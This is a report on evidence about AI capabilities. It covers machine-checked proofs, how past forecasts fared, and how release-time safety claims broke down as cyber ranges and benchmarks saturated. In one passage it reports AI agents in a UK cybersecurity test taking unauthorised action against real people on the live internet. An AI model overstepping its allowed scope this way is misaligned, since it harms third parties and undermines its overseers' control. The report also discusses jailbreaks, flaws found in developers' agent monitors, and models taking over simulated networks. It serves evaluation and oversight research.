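A claim that a model can do a lawyer's job depends on which tasks the testers choose and who judges the work, whereas a proof is either correct or not, and anyone with the right skills or software can check it. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far more than a person could read, yet two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the specialists checked that the statement Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Several independently written programs also checked the reasoning.

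The checking was fast more because of the proof's format than its subject. On the same day, a mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it after the Lean specialists had finished.

Lean can't check whether a proof is new, which was the question in the Erdős episode. Someone has to find the earlier paper. Bloom and the site's users could correct false claims within hours because they knew the literature well, but Alon's proof shows that experts can miss a paper for years. After Sawhney and Sellke's search, Bloom, Tao and others began posting a note on the site when a model had searched for an earlier solution to a problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate",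 because a failed search makes an earlier solution unlikely but can't rule it out.

Claims that a model can't solve a problem take a long time to settle, even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets after the main test, and it solved three more of the 68 conjectures. One of them, the first problem on Bloom's list, dates from 1931. Two of the three took three attempts each to prove. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 63 conjectures that it didn't solve with those budgets and that software.

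## Forecasts of model abilities compared with what happened

Many forecasts made since 2021 about what models would soon do have passed their target dates and can now be checked. On tests with clear right answers, models have beaten the forecasts more often than they have fallen short. Some well-known forecasts were too high, though, and the errors vary too much to correct by a fixed amount.

### How people forecast abilities

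The simplest way to forecast model abilities is to extend a trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and a forecaster can continue that line. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast because scores stop rising as they near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore puts many benchmarks on one scale and extrapolates from that. Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will continue.

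A scaling law starts from training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It usually has the form

error = E + A / C^b

Here C is the compute, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, A and b from small training runs, then calculate the error of a much larger model before training it. For example, if b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above E. But this error only measures how well the model predicts text, so forecasting whether it can fix a bug takes a second, less certain step.

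Forecasters can also pool human judgement. Each person gives a probability, and the organisers take the median or reward whoever proves most accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81.

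### Smooth progress and sudden gains

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. On a task with a hundred steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to 37%. A tester who used only the longer task could record scores near zero for several generations of models and then see a sudden jump, although the models had been improving steadily.

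People disagree about whether such leaps are real, though their views are compatible. Some say the leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear if the tester gives credit for each step. Others say the leap is what matters, because someone who completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack hasn't broken in. A forecaster needs to know whether anyone was measuring the steps beforehand, and how well success on the steps predicts success on the task. The calculation above assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one, which is often false.

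Some gains may also be abrupt at every level. A commenter on a post about the contest described below expected jumps in mathematics, because a model that can reliably do elementary algebra can suddenly attempt many more problems. A developer's decision can also cause a jump. The largest surprise in that contest came from Minerva, which its developers had trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. A forecaster who knew only the trend in compute would have had no reason to expect a jump that month.

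### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems the group had created. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. For MMLU, the set of exam questions, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%.

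The forecasters had given both results very little probability. The contest's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The score models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

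Minerva's result came out on the day the forecasts closed. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but models would still have reached the level forecast for 2025 about three years early. One of the four forecasts, for a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberately altered pictures, was somewhat too high.

Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell well within the predicted ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. The contest's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

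### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to that outcome and to what happened on three benchmarks. Across these outcomes, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

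The four outcomes depend on the same underlying progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology probably doesn't explain the misses. Across all 38 questions that had closed, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula.

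The institute now surveys a standing panel. In August and September 2025, it asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points to an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about a year after the survey. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, followed in November. These results are consistent with the 60% forecast, but few people expected them so soon. Todd reports having given a 7% chance by December 2027, and cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for a comparable result was about 2054.

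Other forecasts overestimated what models would be able to do. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The same collection rates this prediction "mostly false", but adds that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

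### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were an unusual group, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
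|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
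| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, so later respondents had an easier task. Some respondents who underestimated Cybench scores had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the starting figure was already out of date. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year even from the corrected starting figure of about $6.4 billion, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

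*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about AI taking over its own development, overestimated progress on the same coding test, SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, models reached 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead. By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70–90%.

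### METR's and Epoch's trends against the models of 2026

A forecast based on METR's time horizon depends heavily on which past period's trend the forecaster extends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours in late November 2025. If horizons double every seven months, roughly their pace from 2019 to 2025, the best model would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. At those rates, the best model would reach about 64 or 113 hours, respectively, by the same date.

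The result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at least 16 hours, fits the faster trends better than the seven-month trend, which would have given eight or nine hours. It doesn't help much in choosing between the 109-day and 89-day trends, which give about 14 and 18 hours for that date.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the calculation treats uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. Individual horizons are less reliable, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Still, a doubling time of 98 days instead of 89 would lower the forecast for the end of 2026 by about a quarter.

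People who knew the trend well still appear to have guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May, of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

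On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. A line rising from that score by 14 points a year reaches about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about half a year ahead of the line. Part of the difference may come from the index itself, because Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 since October. This is a short test, since Epoch published the trend only in September. A longer forecast could have been much less accurate, because models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and a line at that rate would have reached about 150.

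### Do the errors have a direction?

Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and company leaders slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Todd thinks one reason was a habit of adding percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who adds the same two points to 10% would expect only 12%.

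The evidence shows that forecasters tend to guess too low, especially generalists and especially in mathematics. But this evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of wrong forecasts, because the questions overlap and people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed in an interesting way. When models score 5% on a new benchmark, there is also far more room for a surprisingly high result than a surprisingly low one.

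A simple correction would not have worked either, because raising the 2025 survey's forecasts to allow for past underestimates would have made them more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. It is also easy to overcorrect. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within a few years, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that several models in a row had exceeded expectations on software.

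### Predicting the benchmark or the ability

A forecaster can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what models can do. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, for which the survey's median forecast was almost exact. The benchmark's tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Forecasters seem to recognize this difference. Experts and superforecasters told METR (2025) that models beating humans on RE-Bench would do little to persuade them that AI was about to speed up its own development threefold. Many already expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Success at month-long, open-ended research projects would persuade them more, but would raise their probability of such a speedup only to about 20%.

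Naam presses the objection hardest, and argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of tasks that models can handle at AI companies by a factor of more than 100. His case that models' ability on real work is lower than forecast is strong, as METR's own caveats suggest, but that ability is also improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Benchmark trends may therefore indicate the direction of change fairly well but predict poorly when a company can hand over a job to a model.

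The trend may also hold only for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress clearly sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but warns that it may not have done so on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question can't be resolved.

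Faulty tests make missed forecasts harder to interpret. OpenAI's audit implied that flawed tasks limited honest scores on SWE-bench Verified to about 84%. If so, the median forecast of 88% was out of reach, and its failure shows little about whether the forecasters had overestimated the models. But Claude Mythos Preview later scored well above 84%, so that limit wasn't firm.

Saturation can also make it impossible to tell which forecast was better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed more than 100 hours. The two forecasts can't be compared using METR's original tasks,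 which can't support estimates above 16 hours.

### What a useful forecast contains

The forecast "AI will soon do the work of a software engineer" can't be proven wrong, because its author can always dispute what counts as "soon" or "the work". To be useful to others, a forecast needs a measure, a range with a probability, a date, and a rule set in advance for deciding the result.

After Steinhardt's second round closed, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH by running code, while the forecast had been resolved using a score of 69.6%. Both scores were correct, but they measured different abilities. The organisers had meant to ban calculators, but the ban was in a comment and not in the text of the Metaculus question.

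Some organisers settle forecasting questions by human judgement rather than by a test. One question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's newer panel will settle a similar question by majority vote, using a written definition. Developers can't saturate or withdraw a vote as they can a test, but the result depends on who votes.

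As an illustration for freelance work, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that the best score on the Remote Labor Index will be between 60% and 90% on 31 December 2027. The rule for judging the forecast would require human evaluators, limit the budget for each project and specify which tools the model may use. If the index's makers withdrew it, the rule would either name a replacement or void the forecast. A result of 95% would fall outside the range, but a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one such range in five, so judging the forecaster would take many more forecasts of the same kind.

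## Claims that a model is not dangerous, made at release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what people will do with it. The large developers' safety policies tie this decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. If a model is below the threshold, the developer can release it without those safeguards. The decision then depends on an upper-bound claim, which is a claim that the model lacks some ability. In 2026, models passed several of the tests behind such claims, so those tests could no longer support them.

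### How a failed test supports a release

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. The developer can't try this on real companies, so it builds a simulated network with weaker defences. If the model can't break into this network, it probably can't break into a better-defended one either.

This argument works only if the simulation is easier than the real task and the testers got the model's best performance. A simulation can accidentally be harder than the real task, for example if it lacks a tool that real attackers would have. A capable model can also fail because it was given too little computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. By 2026, AISI was warning that raising the usual limits on computing changes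 how capable an agent appears to be.

If the model does break in, the developer loses the argument, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, since a real network might still stop it. Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Say that evaluators start with a 20% chance that the model can do the dangerous task. A model that can do it would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that can't would pass 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failed test lowers the chance of danger to

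(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 2%

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. With weak elicitation, a dangerous model might pass only 50% of the time and a harmless one 20%, so a model that fails would still have a 14% chance of being dangerous. As models improve, harmless ones start to pass too. If both kinds pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance of danger at 20%.

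### The evals gap

The term "evals gap" (short for "evaluations gap") comes from Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), where it means the shortage of tests good enough to support safety decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for a slightly different problem, the failure of test results to predict what happens in real use.

Apollo, which builds and runs safety tests, found that some policies relied on unfinished tests. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic was still defining some of the thresholds for its fourth AI Safety Level. The existing tests covered only a few of the ways a model might cause harm, and the developers and government staff Apollo spoke to considered them spot checks. A good set of tests could take a small team months to develop, and running it might be only a tenth of the work. Apollo also had no principled way to measure how hard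 testers had tried to elicit an ability.

Apollo expected the gap to grow unless people put much more effort into closing it. More capable models can do more things, so they need more tests, and testing an agent takes longer than asking a chatbot questions. The stakes also rise, because a test result that delays a release by months can cost a developer a lot of money and give it a reason to dispute the test. Apollo still thought that money, people and time could solve all these problems. It stood to gain from such funding, though its reasons for expecting the gap to grow don't depend on that.

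In an essay on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity argued that new benchmarks take so long to build that models may saturate them before they are finished. The employee predicted that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

The essay considered several replacements and found problems with each. It takes months to run a trial measuring how much a model helps people. Outside forecasters may not know the subject well enough, and outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Independent assessors could examine a company's private data, but the public would have to trust the assessors.

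The essay's best point is that developers use all of these methods to look for reassurance. If models keep improving, an accurate test will eventually show that one of them is dangerous, and a better test won't change that. A developer that looks for a harder test every time a model passes one could miss when this happens.

### What developers wrote when their tests ran out

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its fourth safety level for earlier models. According to the LessWrong essay, the company instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

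These people knew the job well, so their opinion is some evidence. But even a unanimous "no" from 16 randomly chosen researchers would be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't rerun their judgement as they could a test.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated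 R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests. These criticisms concern the report's argument and don't show that the risk was high.

Staff surveys can also produce alarming answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a staff survey on productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the card for omitting basic details, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering it. Redwood asked Anthropic to say so if it thought the survey meant little. A developer that discounts its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain should also be wary of their reassurances, although staff can probably answer a yes-or-no question about a familiar job more easily than they can estimate a productivity multiplier.

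OpenAI was more cautious in its wording about GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. It was right not to wait for proof of danger, because the test no longer set an upper bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI also replaced a possibly contaminated test with a private one, built from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and had experts assess the model on hardened software.

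OpenAI now rates Astra as Critical and has released it with safeguards. The safety argument is therefore that the safeguards will prevent dangerous use, and no longer that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. To support this, OpenAI describes internal and external tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But if testers find no jailbreak, concluding that the safeguards work is again an upper-bound claim, this time about what attackers can do. Apollo noted in 2024 that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of its release.

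Some tests still had tasks that Astra couldn't do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" tier. This is a weak upper bound, because a model can do a lot of damage without completing the hardest challenges. The difficulty labels also don't match how hard the challenges are for models, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

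### The UK's simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

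The range had no active defenders, and models could set off security alerts without penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

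No model had yet completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed it in three of ten attempts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models exceeded even that projection.

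AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI didn't plant any route through it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

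On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

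Chance can't explain these results. A model with a true success rate below 78% would complete 12 runs out of 12 less than one time in twenty. It is harder to say what the results imply for a real company, because the test differed from a real attack in several ways:

| Test condition | Probable effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Easier, unless real attackers get round the safeguards |
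| Automatic protection on the machines, but no security staff | Easier |
| One Windows protection was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems | Easier |
| No internet access and no human helping the model | Harder |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment | Unclear |

The setup error, in a router, let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first, and its checks before the test missed the error. The results are good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a way in, but not that they can get in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol should still be fair if that model had the same advantage. AISI will test both starting positions in the next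 version.

AISI treats the results as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it has shown, since a bigger budget or human help could improve their performance. At most, the Zero Energy results could have supported a claim about the upper limit of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities under the conditions AISI tested, and they can no longer support such a claim about the Astra models.

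Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that a model could break into every company or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK organisations on their own.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests on a simulated network give a clear result, but it is much harder to test whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for that too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

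In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests had saturated.

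METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which staff said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

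The October figure doesn't prove that Anthropic's statement was false in August. The figure includes three unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two of them finished training after July. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in a separate document, also published on 5 November.

Anthropic's statement and METR's figure are also hard to compare because "twice as fast" can mean twice the earlier pace or twice the pace without AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. This arithmetic is rough, since AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, but it shows how a company could be past a threshold on one definition and short of it on the other.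 Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it gets free access to models from the companies it reviews.

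Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was measuring. This is a serious reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second independent reviewer bound to secrecy, who could tell the public whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

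Anthropic did invite the investigation and let METR publish its conclusions, and McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stood against its own safety policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also credits the company with disclosing alarming facts in August that it didn't have to reveal. If companies get more criticism for disclosing such facts than for keeping quiet, they will disclose less.

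### The case for learning from use

Supporters of iterative deployment can argue that these failures are a reason to learn from real use rather than to test longer before release. If the best tests saturate within months, and a government institute can't predict which models will pass its own test, a few more weeks with the same tests won't add much. Apollo's point about jailbreaks also supports their argument, because users found within days what developers' own testers had missed. Unlike a test, real use doesn't saturate, and there is no question about whether it resembles the real task.

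Developers can also give some users more access to a model than others. OpenAI's published results for Astra's hacking abilities come from a special access programme, not from the default version. The company has also trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model from everyone at once. Monitoring can detect the effects of scaffolds that people invent after release, which developers can't account for in a safety claim made beforehand.

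Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes its trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this lag might not hold for the more recent jumps in ability. If it does, a developer that spends four months on extra tests could use up most of the time defenders would have had with the better model before open-weight models caught up.

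This argument works well for harms that are frequent, visible and limited, such as bad advice, clumsy fraud or a chatbot that insults customers. The developer sees the first examples and fixes the problem before there are many more. Monitoring protects much less well when a single successful attempt would be a disaster, because a fix after the first success would come too late. If monitoring stops 99.9% of attempts and people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

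Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk as a result. METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found new vulnerabilities at both companies after about three weeks' work.

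Some harms happen before a model is released. In July, AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's acceleration also came partly from models that the public had never used. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough. The same argument also applies to relying on what happens after release. For these harms, tests and safeguards have to come before a company's own staff start using the model widely.

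A developer also cannot withdraw a model once someone else has a copy, whether the developer published it or a thief took it. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the abilities AISI saw in Zero Energy. No company will be able to monitor or recall those copies. Until then, staged release gives defenders some months to find and repair the weaknesses such models could exploit, provided the defenders get early access and act on what they find.

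## Written standards and laws for reporting evaluations

Outsiders can judge a developer's claims about a model only if the developer's report describes the tests in enough detail, and many reports leave out even the margin of error. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 peer-reviewed benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure doesn't cover developers' launch announcements.

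Researchers, government agencies and lawmakers have since written rules for evaluations. Some call for developers to test their models, some to publish the results, and some to let other people check them. A developer can do any of these without the others.

### Comparing two models

Many of the statistical norms in these rules appear in a 2024 paper by Miller, who works at Anthropic and took the methods from other experimental sciences. One of his main recommendations is to compare models question by question.

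Suppose two models attempt the same 500 software bugs. Model A fixes 400 of them (80%) and model B fixes 415 (83%), as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 385 | 15 |
| A fails | 30 | 70 |

Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 500) ≈ 2.5 points

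and the 95% interval for B's lead would run from −1.8 to 7.8 points. On that evidence the models could easily be equally good.

But both models passed or both failed on 455 of the bugs, which therefore don't favour either one. A paired comparison gives each bug a difference d, which is +1 if only B fixed it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is 15/500, or 0.03. Its variance is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error is

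√(0.0891 / 500) ≈ 1.3 points

The interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and B is probably better. Pairing narrows the interval because models tend to fail on the same bugs. If these two models' results had differed on 135 bugs instead of 45, with the same totals, the interval would have been −1.5 to 7.5 points, hardly narrower than before.

This calculation still assumes that the bugs are unrelated. Suppose 50 of them come from one project, which accounts for 10 of B's net gain of 15 bugs. B may just be good at that project. Miller's correction for related questions, called clustering, subtracts the average of 0.03 from each d and adds up the results within each project before squaring the sums. For this project the sum is 10 − 50 × 0.03 = 8.5. That alone gives a standard error of √(8.5²)/500, or 1.7 points, and the other projects can only increase it. At its narrowest, the interval would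 run from −0.3 to 6.3 points.

The same method can be used before a test to work out how many questions it needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

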